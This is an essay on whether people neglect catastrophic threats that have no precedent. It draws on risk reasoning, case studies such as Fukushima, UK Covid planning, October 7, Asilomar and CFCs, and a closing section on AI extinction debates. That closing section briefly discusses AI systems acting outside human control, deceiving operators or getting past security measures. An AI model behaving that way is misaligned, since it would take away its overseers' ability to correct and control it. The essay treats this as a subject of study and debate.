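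The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if readers examined every journal as closely as the leading ones. Physicists also make mistakes in high-stakes work. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The explosion reached 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

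Critics of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No argument is reliable enough to justify a number that small, so any realistic upper limit on the risk must depend mostly on the chance that the safety assessment was flawed.

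The weak point is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it was for the collider. They calculated that, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flawed assessment, it would have to be below 0.15 per cent to keep expected deaths under a limit of 1,000, and they thought it overly bold to assume this without further argument. But a flaw in a proof of safety is not itself evidence of danger, so it leaves people with the probability they had reason to assign before they read the proof. For most imagined disasters, that may be very low.

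Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not rule out every action, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. They say no plausible mechanism connects pencils with the end of the world, so not dropping one is just as likely to cause it.

They recommend using several independent arguments, so that one can hold if another fails. Mangano and a colleague did this for the collider. They argued that black holes would evaporate, and that any stable ones would probably keep an electric charge. If both claims were wrong and such black holes were dangerous, the ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

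### The anthropic shadow

The stars matter to that argument because the Earth's own survival may be weaker evidence. If a catastrophe had wiped out all life on Earth, nobody would be here to record it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that historical records therefore lead people to underestimate how often catastrophes that destroy their observers occur.

In their example, a supervolcano has a 1 in 2 chance of erupting in each period of history, and life has only a 1 in 10 chance of surviving each eruption. Any observers must be on a planet where no eruption was fatal, and such planets tend to have had few eruptions. The average survivor's records will show one in about:

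0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11

of the periods. The true chance is 5.5 times as high.

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion, because survival is evidence that eruptions are rare. In an invented example, a million dangerous planets each have a 1 in 2 chance of an eruption per period, and a million calm planets each have a 1 in 11 chance. On both kinds of planet, life has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving each eruption.

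| | Dangerous planets | Calm planets |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Life survives 11 periods | about 1,400 | about 391,000 |
| Life survives, with exactly one eruption on record | about 540 | about 38,600 |

Now suppose that observers find one eruption in 11 periods. They should conclude that the chance of an eruption is probably close to the 1 in 11 they have seen, because surviving calm planets with this record outnumber surviving dangerous planets with it by about 70 to 1. About 39 per cent of surviving dangerous planets have this record, compared with about 10 per cent of surviving calm ones, but these percentages alone are misleading because so few dangerous planets survive.

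Defenders of the anthropic shadow might compare observers to someone fishing with a wide-meshed net, who learns nothing about small fish by failing to catch any. Thomas replies that the size of the mesh usually doesn't depend on what lives in the pond, whereas the existence of observers after a long history does depend on how dangerous that history was. He also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth from a safe distance. The Martian could treat the planet's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare, and a person on Earth who knows the same facts has no good reason to conclude otherwise.

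He acknowledges that his argument relies on a disputed view of how people should reason about their own place in the world. If he is right, one of the mistakes that Ord and colleagues cited was not a mistake. They say that an American collider ran for five years on a flawed safety report before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that it ignored the anthropic shadow. Their general point would hardly be weakened, though, because the published correction would be wrong instead.

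The dispute matters much more for natural disasters than for new technologies. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If we can take that record at face value, the rule of three puts the natural risk of human extinction below about 1 in 67,000 a year. But the record can't put a similar limit on the risk from a new technology, because the technology did not exist during those years.

### The case for ignoring most imagined threats

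A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that imagined catastrophes deserve much attention, because most of them never happen. Writers on failures of imagination usually start with a disaster and look for someone who foresaw it, such as the professor who predicted a raid on Hawaii two days before Pearl Harbor. A fair test would take everything people had predicted and count how much of it came true.

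The rule of three helps the sceptic here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts described 1,000 different catastrophes 25 years ago and none has occurred. Each has only a short record, but together they have had 25,000 chances to happen, so their average probability is probably below:

3/25,000 ≈ 1 in 8,300 a year

This is a reasonable starting point for a new warning when nothing else is known about it. But a few of the threats may be much more likely than the average, and precautions may have prevented some of the others. The rule also assumes that the threats are independent, which would be wrong if one war could set off many of them.

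People can also choose a reference class to suit their case. Someone who fears a new drug can compare it with thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, while the new drug's manufacturer can compare it with aspirin. In the contrast agent example, comparing the new agent with the old one was reasonable because both did the same job in the same kind of patient. Threats without precedent seldom have such a close match, so the answer can depend largely on which comparison is chosen.

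The sceptic also objects that if the possible harm is big enough, even a minute probability seems to justify almost any precaution. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises you a reward tomorrow so large that, on paper, even a tiny chance of getting it makes handing over the wallet worthwhile. Officials who reasoned this way would let whoever described the largest catastrophe dictate their decisions.

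Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that calculations often exaggerate the value of preventing human extinction, partly because they ignore other dangers. Extinction would remove all future generations, which can make the loss look unlimited. But if humanity faced a 10 per cent risk of extinction every century from other causes, it would last only about ten more centuries on average. Preventing one catastrophe would then save those centuries rather than millions of years, so the loss would still be enormous but limited.

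### The worse the outcome, the lower the bar

Price thinks that people who dismiss unlikely catastrophes often ask whether the event is likely, when they should ask whether it is unlikely enough to ignore given how bad it would be. The worse the outcome, the smaller its probability must be before anyone can safely ignore it. For example, emergency doctors examine many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is so much worse than a false alarm.

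People who say that something is safe should need stronger evidence than people who say that it might not be. On the day before Challenger's last flight, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied its booster rockets, argued for hours that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. A NASA manager asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The engineers could not prove that the seals would fail, but with seven lives at stake, the people who wanted to launch should have had to show that it was safe.

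Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk to the human species. By the rule of three, it would take 30 million trials without an accident to show that a danger was that small, and a theoretical calculation would run into the problem of flawed arguments. Hardly any new technology with a plausible way of causing extinction could meet this standard. The standard is useful only if "plausible" excludes most of what people can imagine, which is also how Ord and his colleagues dealt with the pencil.

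Price relies on experts to make that distinction. He accepts that Pascal's mugging is a reasonable worry, but thinks a practical answer has to depend on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. He was writing about advanced AI, where he thought the claimed probabilities of disaster were far too large for the objection to apply. He answers the complaint that such probabilities are not objective by saying that risk managers often have to work with rough and disputed estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. Relying on experts is difficult for officials when the experts disagree, as they do about AI, or when the only people who understand a technology are the ones building it.

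Taking a threat seriously need not mean paying for a complete defence against it. A precaution is worth its cost, on a simple calculation, if:

probability of the threat × harm the precaution would be expected to prevent > cost

Suppose an attack would cause $100 billion in damage. A defence that would certainly stop it costs $10 billion, so it is worth building only if the chance of the attack is above 1 in 10. A study costs $1 million and has a 1 in 10 chance of finding a very cheap way to stop the attack, so it is worth commissioning if the chance of the attack is above 1 in 10,000. An official who puts that chance at 1 in 1,000 should commission the study but not build the defence.

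## Do governments always neglect threats that have never occurred?

Governments sometimes act on threats without precedent. The United States quarantined its first lunar astronauts in case they had brought back microbes, and it banned CFCs from most spray cans seven years before scientists reported a serious loss of ozone. Inquiries into disasters seldom look at such cases, but a fair comparison needs both heeded and ignored warnings.

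### Japan's forgotten tsunami

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The water rose about 15.5 metres above normal sea level and flooded generators and batteries. Operators could no longer cool the reactors, and three suffered severe core damage.

The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had always known that the plant needed protection from tsunamis. When TEPCO planned it in the 1960s, engineers usually estimated the largest wave to expect from past waves. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), an American review, lists the company's original estimate and the later ones.

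| Date | Basis of the estimate | Wave height at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–72 | Tsunami from the 1960 earthquake in Chile | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | New method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | Trial calculation for a magnitude 8.2 earthquake nearby | 8.4–10.2 m, reaching 13.7–15.7 m on land |
| 2008 | Trial calculation for a repeat of the tsunami of 869 | 8.7–9.2 m |
| 2009 | The 2002 method with newer data | 6.1 m |

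TEPCO raised some seawater pumps after the 2002 and 2009 estimates but changed nothing at the plant in response to the trial calculations. Its staff gave the National Research Council three reasons:

1. Nobody had recorded an earthquake of about magnitude 8 off the coast of Fukushima.
2. Neither the society of civil engineers nor government agencies thought that a large tsunami could start there.
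3. Researchers had not yet located the source of the tsunami of 869 and needed more surveys.

The claim about government agencies is hard to reconcile with TEPCO's calculation, which was based on a government research body's conclusion that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, the deep fault offshore. A TEPCO spokesman later said the company had assumed "severe conditions without reasonable wave source models", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*.

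Taleb criticized the designers for trusting the historical record, but they hadn't used all of it. The Jogan tsunami of 869 flooded an area comparable to that of the 2011 tsunami. Geologists found its deposits under the coastal plain, and in 2001 researchers suggested that such waves recurred every 800 to 1,100 years. A senior geologist warned a government committee about them in June 2009.

If a tsunami like Jogan strikes at random about once every 1,000 years, a plant that runs for 40 years has roughly a 4 per cent chance of being hit by one. That is a high probability for an event that could melt several reactors.

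TEPCO left the plant unchanged and asked the society of civil engineers to review its methods, which would take until about 2012. The review was reasonable, but it did not prevent TEPCO from adding cheap protection in the meantime. The National Research Council suggested that TEPCO could have sealed doorways, moved pumps, raised the generators and batteries, or put spare equipment on higher ground. It accepted that these measures might not have saved the plant, but they could have given operators more time to restore power.

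Few people could have pressed TEPCO to do more. *TEPCO knew of tsunami danger in 2008* reports that two senior executives saw the results in 2008, but the nuclear regulator did not receive them until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

TEPCO reacted differently to a danger it had experienced. After an earthquake shook another of its plants in 2007, the company added an earthquake-resistant emergency centre and a new fire-fighting system at Fukushima Daiichi, and both helped staff there in 2011.

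In *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, Synolakis and Kânoğlu compare Fukushima Daiichi with Onagawa, a nuclear plant further north that survived a tsunami of about the same height almost undamaged. The main part of Onagawa stood above the water. Its survival shows that Japanese engineers could build a plant to withstand such a wave.

The 2008 estimate of 15.7 metres was close to the actual 15.5 partly by luck, because TEPCO had assumed a much smaller earthquake than the one that happened. The makers of the official hazard maps had divided the coast into zones and had not considered that one earthquake might break through several at once.

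### Britain's plan for influenza

Before Covid-19, British officials had imagined a pandemic that would kill hundreds of thousands of people. The government's 2019 risk assessment estimated that, in a reasonable worst case, an influenza pandemic could kill 820,000 people and any other new infectious disease could kill 200. By June 2023, Covid-19, a disease caused by a new coronavirus, had killed more than 225,000 people in the UK.

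*Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry (Hallett, 2024), concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". It traced the planning figure of 200 deaths from a new disease to SARS, another coronavirus disease, which killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003 but nobody in the UK. In 2013 an expert committee told the Department of Health that a new disease on this scale was likely, but that the committee could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything larger. Officials then planned as if there would be no larger outbreak.

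This was an example of the Lucretius problem, with a very short record. Before 2020 there had been three large coronavirus outbreaks that stopped short of a pandemic, one of SARS and two of a related disease, MERS. After three such outbreaks, Laplace's rule gives a 20 per cent chance that the next will become a pandemic. This estimate is crude because the outbreaks were too alike to count as independent trials, but it shows that the record offered little reassurance.

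Officials had reasons for concentrating on influenza. It had caused three pandemics in the twentieth century, so officials calculated a 3 per cent chance of another each year. Experts in many countries also agreed that it was the greatest danger. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, told the Inquiry that her staff lacked the capacity to plan for many different pandemics.

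Yet the government had also rehearsed for a coronavirus. In Exercise Alice, in February 2016, health officials simulated a MERS outbreak with 50 confirmed cases and about 650 contacts. They discussed South Korea, which had quarantined some 17,000 people during a real outbreak the year before. The officials drew up 12 actions, but according to Hallett, the health department never assigned them to anyone. Officials completed only some of the work, and never wrote a planned briefing paper on South Korea, even though it would have cost almost nothing.

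Exercise Cygnus, a much larger influenza rehearsal that October, involved more than 950 people. Its organisers reported that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. Ministers then asked for work on more radical ways to slow the spread of a virus, but the board that officials set up left this work out of its plan and did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019.

No British exercise rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Planners largely assumed that they could treat the victims of a pandemic but not stop its spread. South Korea, after MERS, and Taiwan, after SARS, had built systems to find and isolate cases, and used them quickly in January 2020. Both differ from Britain in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that direct experience of a small outbreak can prepare a country for a large one.

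Scientists had warned about coronaviruses for years, so Hallett rejected several witnesses' description of Covid-19 as a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. But she accepted that nobody could reasonably expect the UK to have been fully prepared for an unknown disease on such a scale. Her criticism is strongest where the neglected work was cheap and officials had already asked for it.

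### A battle plan that Israel already had

On 7 October 2023 fighters from Hamas, the Islamist group that governed Gaza, broke through the border fence and killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel. *Israel knew Hamas’ attack plan more than a year ago*, by Bergman and Goldman in The New York Times, described a Hamas document of about 40 pages that Israeli officials had code-named "Jericho Wall". The plan included an opening barrage of rockets, drones to disable cameras and guns along the border, and gunmen crossing by paraglider, on motorcycles and on foot, all of which Hamas used in the attack.

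Israeli experts had judged the plan beyond Hamas's abilities. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence agency, reported that Hamas had spent a day practising something very similar. A colonel in the division guarding Gaza called the scenario "totally imaginative" and advised colleagues to "wait patiently", according to The Jerusalem Post. One colleague replied that a scenario had also seemed imaginary before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, when Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel.

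*Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) quotes a lieutenant colonel as saying "It sounds imaginary to me", which may be the same reply. The paper found that Israeli leaders believed Hamas wanted to govern Gaza in peace, and had moved intelligence resources to Iran, the Lebanese group Hezbollah and the West Bank. Evidence that Hamas was training for an invasion didn't change this belief, because leaders thought the training was for show.

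The plan also exceeded what the army had prepared for. ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* reports that the army's Southern Command's most extreme scenario involved several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points. In November 2022, the command devoted one page of a roughly 60-page document to a large above-ground assault, which it called a "raid". The General Staff worried mainly about rockets, which Hamas had fired at Israel many times.

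Some officers also lacked information that would have made the plan look more serious. Israeli intelligence had found an early version in 2018 and a detailed one in May 2022, but some senior officers who read the later version did not know about the earlier one. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, said he learned of the plan only after the attack. Shortly before the attack, the army set up red teams to question its assumptions about Hamas, but ynet reports that in late September they largely agreed with the prevailing view.

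Israel's domestic security agency, Shin Bet, similarly found in its own inquiry that it had known of the plan since 2018 and had not thought it realistic, according to Michigan Public (2025). In July 2026 Roni Numa, the retired general investigating the army's handling of the plan, said officers had failed to understand it "for nearly a decade", as Israel National News's *October 7th massacre* (2026) reports.

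The failure was mostly dismissal, and the officers had better evidence than their American counterparts had in 2001. But having an enemy's plan doesn't show that the enemy will use it, since armed groups draw up plans they never carry out. The July exercise should have counted for more, because it showed that Hamas was practising.

### Quarantine for lunar microbes

Few biologists in the 1960s expected to find life on the Moon, which has no air or liquid water. But some, including the Nobel Prize-winning geneticist Joshua Lederberg, warned that even a small chance of bringing back a dangerous organism deserved precautions. In 1964 scientists advising the National Academy of Sciences recommended a quarantine. NASA built a sealed laboratory in Houston for the astronauts and the rocks they brought back, and worked with a committee that included public health and agriculture officials.

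The Apollo 11 crew stayed in isolation until 21 days after they left the Moon. The quarantine laboratory cost taxpayers several million dollars, out of about $25 billion for the whole programme.

The Apollo 11 quarantine leaked from the start. After the capsule landed in the Pacific in July 1969, a swimmer opened the hatch to pass in protective suits, letting out cabin air and possibly lunar dust. NASA could have prevented this by keeping the crew sealed inside until a crane lifted the capsule onto the ship, but it considered that too risky for the astronauts. At the Houston laboratory, gloves and seals failed, and exposed workers had to join the quarantine.

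NASA dropped the quarantine after Apollo 14, having found no lunar life. The astronauts had probably never carried anything dangerous, but if they had, the precautions might not have contained it. The government took the threat seriously enough to build a laboratory, but it was unwilling to accept much extra danger to the crew.

### The Asilomar rules

In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped and spread. Berg postponed the experiment, and in July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to suspend certain kinds of work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms.

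About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume. They disagreed about the danger, and nobody had any record of accidents to consult. They settled on rules that matched the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment:

- Researchers could do the safest experiments in an ordinary laboratory.
- Riskier ones needed sealed cabinets or special rooms, and bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside.
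- Scientists would put off the most dangerous experiments altogether.

In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, made similar rules a condition of its grants. The rules delayed research and required extra equipment, much of it bought with public money. Private companies did not have to follow them.

No known epidemic has come from such an experiment. That alone does not show whether the rules worked or the danger was small, but the NIH began to relax the rules within a few years and still no disaster followed, so the original fears were probably too great. The scientists had expected to learn more as they went, and had made rules that were easy to loosen.

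### Spray cans and the ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published an argument that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that propelled most spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they drift intact into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

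Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the reaction unchanged, so it can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Chemists could test these reactions in a laboratory, but nobody had observed any loss of ozone from CFCs in the atmosphere. Manufacturers called the theory unproven. The National Academy of Sciences broadly supported it in 1976, and in 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs from nearly all American spray cans.

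Manufacturers paid to convert their factories, and chemical companies lost sales. But many Americans had already stopped buying the cans, and substitute propellants such as butane were cheaper, though flammable.

The government left CFCs largely unregulated in refrigerators and air conditioners, where they were harder to replace, although these released the same chlorine. The chemistry, the experts and the agencies were the same in both cases, so officials most likely treated them differently because of the cost of substitutes.

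In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica in spring had fallen by roughly a third. Chemists had predicted a far smaller loss because they had overlooked reactions on the surface of icy clouds. Governments agreed to limit CFCs of all kinds only in 1987, after seeing the damage. The spray-can ban therefore shows that a government can act before harm is visible, but that such action may be limited.

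### The year 2000 computer fault

Many early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900. Some programmers warned about this in the 1970s, but most organisations did little until the mid-1990s. By then businesses had begun to see small failures, such as shop terminals rejecting bank cards that expired in 2000. Engineers could also test a computer by setting its clock forward.

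The US Commerce Department estimated in 1999 that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on repairs. The federal government's share was over $8 billion, and other owners mostly paid to fix their own systems. Governments coordinated the work, and Congress encouraged companies to share information by limiting their legal liability for doing so.

Only scattered computer failures occurred on 1 January 2000. Critics pointed out that countries that had spent much less, such as Italy and Russia, also had few problems. Defenders replied that those countries relied less on computers and benefited from repairs that software companies had already made. Testers had found real faults, so some of the work was necessary, but nobody can say how much of the $100 billion needed to be spent.

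### What might explain the difference

| Case | Did experts agree on how the harm would happen? | Was there a deadline? | Were useful measures cheap? | Could some body act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima | Partly; they disputed where a large wave could start | No | Some were | Yes |
| Covid-19 planning | Largely | No | Some were | Yes, but responsibility was scattered |
| Hamas's attack | No; most officers doubted Hamas's ability or intention | No known date | Some were | Yes |
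| Apollo quarantine | No; most doubted there was any lunar life | Yes | Yes, compared with Apollo | Yes |
| Asilomar | No | No | Fairly | Yes |
| CFC spray cans | Largely; they disputed the amount of ozone loss | No | Yes | Yes |
| Year 2000 fault | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, each system's owner |

All seven cases had a body able to act, so having one can't explain why some threats were neglected and others weren't, though a threat that no institution is responsible for might be more likely to be neglected. Expert agreement doesn't explain it either. Britain neglected the threat of a coronavirus pandemic even though its scientists largely agreed that one was possible, while the biologists at Asilomar acted despite disagreeing.

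A deadline probably helps. Programmers had known about the problem with two-digit years for decades, but most organisations began repairs only as 2000 approached. None of the neglected threats had a known date, so officials could always put off the work. But a deadline isn't always necessary, since neither the Asilomar rules nor the spray-can ban had a fixed one.

Low cost makes action easier, as the different treatment of spray cans and refrigerators suggests, but it is not enough by itself. TEPCO neglected cheap measures, and British officials did not write even a briefing paper. The year 2000 repairs show that organisations will also spend a great deal when they are sure a fault exists and know when it will cause failures.

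Two other differences fit the cases better. In every case where someone acted, the danger came from something that people were doing or had made, so somebody could delay, redesign or repair it. The failures involved an earthquake, a virus and an enemy. Fukushima fits this pattern only partly, because TEPCO could have altered the plant.

The warnings that led to action were also public. Berg's letter and the CFC paper appeared in scientific journals, and newspapers covered lunar germs and the year 2000 fault. By contrast, TEPCO kept its trial calculations to itself for years, and Israel kept "Jericho Wall" secret. According to Hallett, the body representing English local councils obtained the report on Exercise Cygnus only after a legal case in 2020 and did not learn of Exercise Alice until 2022. A secret warning is easier to drop because few people can ask what became of it. But Israel could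 hardly have published a captured plan, and publicity can spread exaggerated fears.

### Two general theories of neglect

In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) explains why societies might neglect rare catastrophes. In a "tragedy of the commons", people overuse something they share, such as a fishery, but they can see the damage and learn to cooperate. Wiener argues that people can't learn this way from rare catastrophes. They have no examples to recall, they feel little more concern for a million victims than for a few, and legal penalties do little to deter them because the disaster might destroy the courts or bankrupt whoever caused it.

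Wiener concludes that the best reason for precaution is the inability to learn from experience, not uncertainty in general. Society can survive learning about many uncertain dangers by trial and error, but some catastrophes might leave nobody to learn from them. He also expects experts to worry more than the public about such risks, whereas the public usually worries more than experts about dramatic, familiar dangers.

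The contrast between Britain and South Korea fits the theory's claim about experience, as does TEPCO's response to the 2007 earthquake. Asilomar fits his expectation about experts, since biologists raised the alarm before the public had heard of recombinant DNA. But many of the people who dismissed the danger at Fukushima and in Israel were experts themselves.

Most of these cases are a weak test of Wiener's theory, which is about global catastrophes, whereas Japan, Britain and Israel could all hold inquiries afterwards. The closest match is ozone loss, which was global and slow to reverse. The United States took an early precaution against it, while most countries waited for evidence of damage.

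Wiener also warns that a precaution against one risk can create another. NASA faced this trade-off in the Pacific, where better protection against microbes would have put the astronauts in more danger.

Richard Clarke, the former White House counterterrorism coordinator, and R. P. Eddy proposed a different theory in *Warnings* (2017), their study of experts whose correct warnings went unheeded. They called these experts Cassandras, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. One of their 24 factors for recognising such cases is "initial occurrence syndrome", the tendency to ignore a predicted event because it has never happened. NDU Press (2017) lists other factors, including responsibility spread among too many people and an overcrowded agenda.

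TEPCO clearly reasoned this way, repeatedly pointing out that no such earthquake was on record off Fukushima. British officials made a similar mistake when they assumed that a coronavirus outbreak would be no worse than SARS, and the Israeli army's scenarios fell well short of an invasion. In an interview with Big Think, Clarke complains that decision makers treat a lack of precedent as a good reason to ignore a prediction, although history is full of first occurrences.

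But the threats in the four cases where people acted were also new, so the syndrome alone can't explain when governments fail. Clarke also attributes failures to decision makers asking which other experts agree with a warning, MIT News reports. This fits the Israeli case, where only two or three junior analysts insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan, but not Asilomar, where scientists who disagreed about the danger still agreed on precautions.

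How Clarke and Eddy chose their cases is a larger problem. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke says the project began with the observation that investigators often find an ignored expert after a disaster. That starting point leaves out experts whose equally confident warnings were wrong. Bayesian Investor (2018), in a blog review of the book, thought Clarke and Eddy chose warnings fairly well but did not explain how.

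### How far seven cases can go

The four cases of government action refute the claim that governments always neglect threats without precedent. They don't show how often governments neglect such threats, because the cases are famous examples and not a random sample.

Nor can seven cases establish why some governments acted. Suppose that a feature has nothing to do with action and is present in each case with a probability of one half. The chance that it appears in all four cases of action and none of the three failures is:

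(1/2)⁷ = 1/128

A researcher who tries 20 such features, each independent of the others, still has about a 1 in 7 chance of finding at least one that fits perfectly. The source of the danger and how public the warnings were are the kind of features that people notice after reading the cases, so they need to be tested on other cases.

The comparison also leaves out threats that governments ignored and that never happened. There may be many of these, and nobody holds an inquiry into them. In some cases the danger was probably real and officials were lucky, and in others they were right to do nothing. Lunar microbes would be among these threats if NASA had not quarantined the Apollo astronauts.

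## Are catastrophic AI scenarios dismissed because they have no precedent?

Investigators could judge the people who discounted warnings at Fukushima and in Israel because the disasters happened. With advanced AI, it is not yet possible to tell whether people who discount the warnings are failing to imagine a real danger or are right to ignore a false alarm.

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, gathered signatures from AI researchers and executives for a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many of them worry most about loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction in ways people cannot readily stop or reverse. In other scenarios, people use AI to make biological weapons or to keep a dictatorship in power permanently.

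Some sceptics reject catastrophic AI scenarios because nothing like them has happened. More sceptics say they don't see how such a catastrophe would happen, which is a better objection.

### The argument from psychology

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, was early to argue that people neglect such dangers. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, started from the research on flood plains, where people treated the floods they had seen as the worst that could come. He suggested that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction in the same way, because it has never happened. He cited no experiment on extinction itself.

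Some of his other explanations don't involve precedent. One is that people judge whether there is an emergency by watching each other. Psychologists in the 1960s let smoke seep into a room where people were waiting. Of those who were alone, 75 per cent went to report it, compared with 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. People who see that officials are calm about AI may likewise conclude there is nothing to worry about, while the officials are drawing the same conclusion from everyone else's calm.

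Yudkowsky also warned readers not to use such findings to attack their opponents. He thought anyone who accuses an opponent of bias should first show that the opponent has the facts wrong. On how fast AI would improve, he wrote that "no amount of psychologizing can tell you the exact slope of that curve". He included himself in the warning, recalling that he had once given a 90 per cent chance that AI would be developed between 2005 and 2025, a forecast he now considered "complete gibberish".

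### "Purely hypothetical"

Price collected several press dismissals of catastrophic AI risk in 2023. The editors of Nature contrasted existential risks from AI with "actual risks". A Washington Post article called extinction "a purely hypothetical risk" and quoted critics who thought the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". But every danger is hypothetical before it first happens, as suicide hijacking with airliners was in 1999, so calling a risk hypothetical doesn't show how likely it is.

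The investor Marc Andreessen made a fuller argument that year on a podcast hosted by the computer scientist Lex Fridman. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, broke it down into premises, which come to roughly this:

1. Arguments that AI will destroy humanity make no testable predictions, so nobody can show them to be false.
2. Claims of that kind are religious speculation and not science.
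3. Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and this claim is extraordinary.
4. The scenarios contradict themselves, because the AI has to be clever enough to destroy the world but stupid enough to follow a rule blindly.

The third premise comes closest to the mistake Schelling described, confusing the unfamiliar with the improbable. Andreessen makes that mistake if by "extraordinary" he only means that nothing similar has happened. If he means that the claim conflicts with something scientists already know, he has a good reason for doubt, but he needs to say what it conflicts with.

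Nobody can test in advance whether AI will cause extinction, but researchers can test individual steps toward it. Eliezer Yudkowsky said on a podcast that the critical moment comes when an AI system can deceive its operators or get past security measures. Researchers can check for both abilities without waiting for a disaster.

The fourth premise is about how the catastrophe would happen, and it would still matter if there were a precedent. The usual reply is that the AI need not be stupid, because it could understand what people want and still pursue something else.

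Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers in *AI going rogue?* and concluded that existential scenarios can be neither proved nor disproved, only judged more or less plausible, which is a milder version of Andreessen's first premise. They also found that many of the papers defined dangerous AI by hard-to-observe qualities such as consciousness, and that few discussed the infrastructure, companies and politics that such a system would depend on. These criticisms of the papers are fair, but they are weaker evidence about the danger, partly because, as Bareis and colleagues acknowledge, much of the debate takes place in books, blogs and commentaries that their review left out.

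### How often sceptics appeal to precedent

To compare many sceptics besides Andreessen, Truong and colleagues used language models to summarise what guests said about AI in nearly 500 episodes of Fridman's podcast and to divide each argument into its premises. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation.

The researchers then grouped the arguments about extinction by the reasoning behind them. The optimistic side of their catalogue has 101 entries, including these:

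| Optimistic argument | Times used |
|---|---|
| There is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. | 10 |
| The danger comes from people misusing AI, not from AI acting by itself. | 8 |
| AI did not evolve, so it has no drive to dominate or survive. | 6 |
| AI will help to solve other threats to humanity. | 6 |
| Other catastrophes are more credible and deserve attention first. | 5 |
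| A valid probability needs earlier cases and a known mechanism. | 2 |
| Fear of AI comes from fiction and culture. | 2 |

Only two of the 101 entries include an explicit demand for earlier cases, and both also include a demand for a mechanism. Six concerned guests blamed complacency and denial, including complacency that comes from never having had an AI catastrophe. Concerned guests therefore accused others of wrongly dismissing catastrophic scenarios for lack of precedent more often than sceptics openly dismissed them on that ground.

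Truong and colleagues also compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments in pairs and looked for the first point on which each pair disagreed. On average, 40 per cent of these disagreements were about cause and effect, such as whether better AI systems are easier or harder to control, and 26 per cent were about forecasts. Another 11 per cent were about value judgements, a category that included disputes over what counts as good evidence.

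The guests were not a random sample of sceptics, and many of them worked in technology. The count also covers only the reasons people gave in public, which may not be the ones that convinced them. Someone who finds an AI catastrophe absurd because nothing like it has ever happened may look for a technical objection afterwards. Two in 101 is therefore a minimum, and the study doesn't show how much higher the true figure is.

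### Doubts about the mechanism

Some sceptics cite precedents too. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Fridman that AI would become more capable gradually and that engineers would add safeguards along the way. He compared AI to the turbojet, which engineers made reliable over decades without starting from a general theory of safety.

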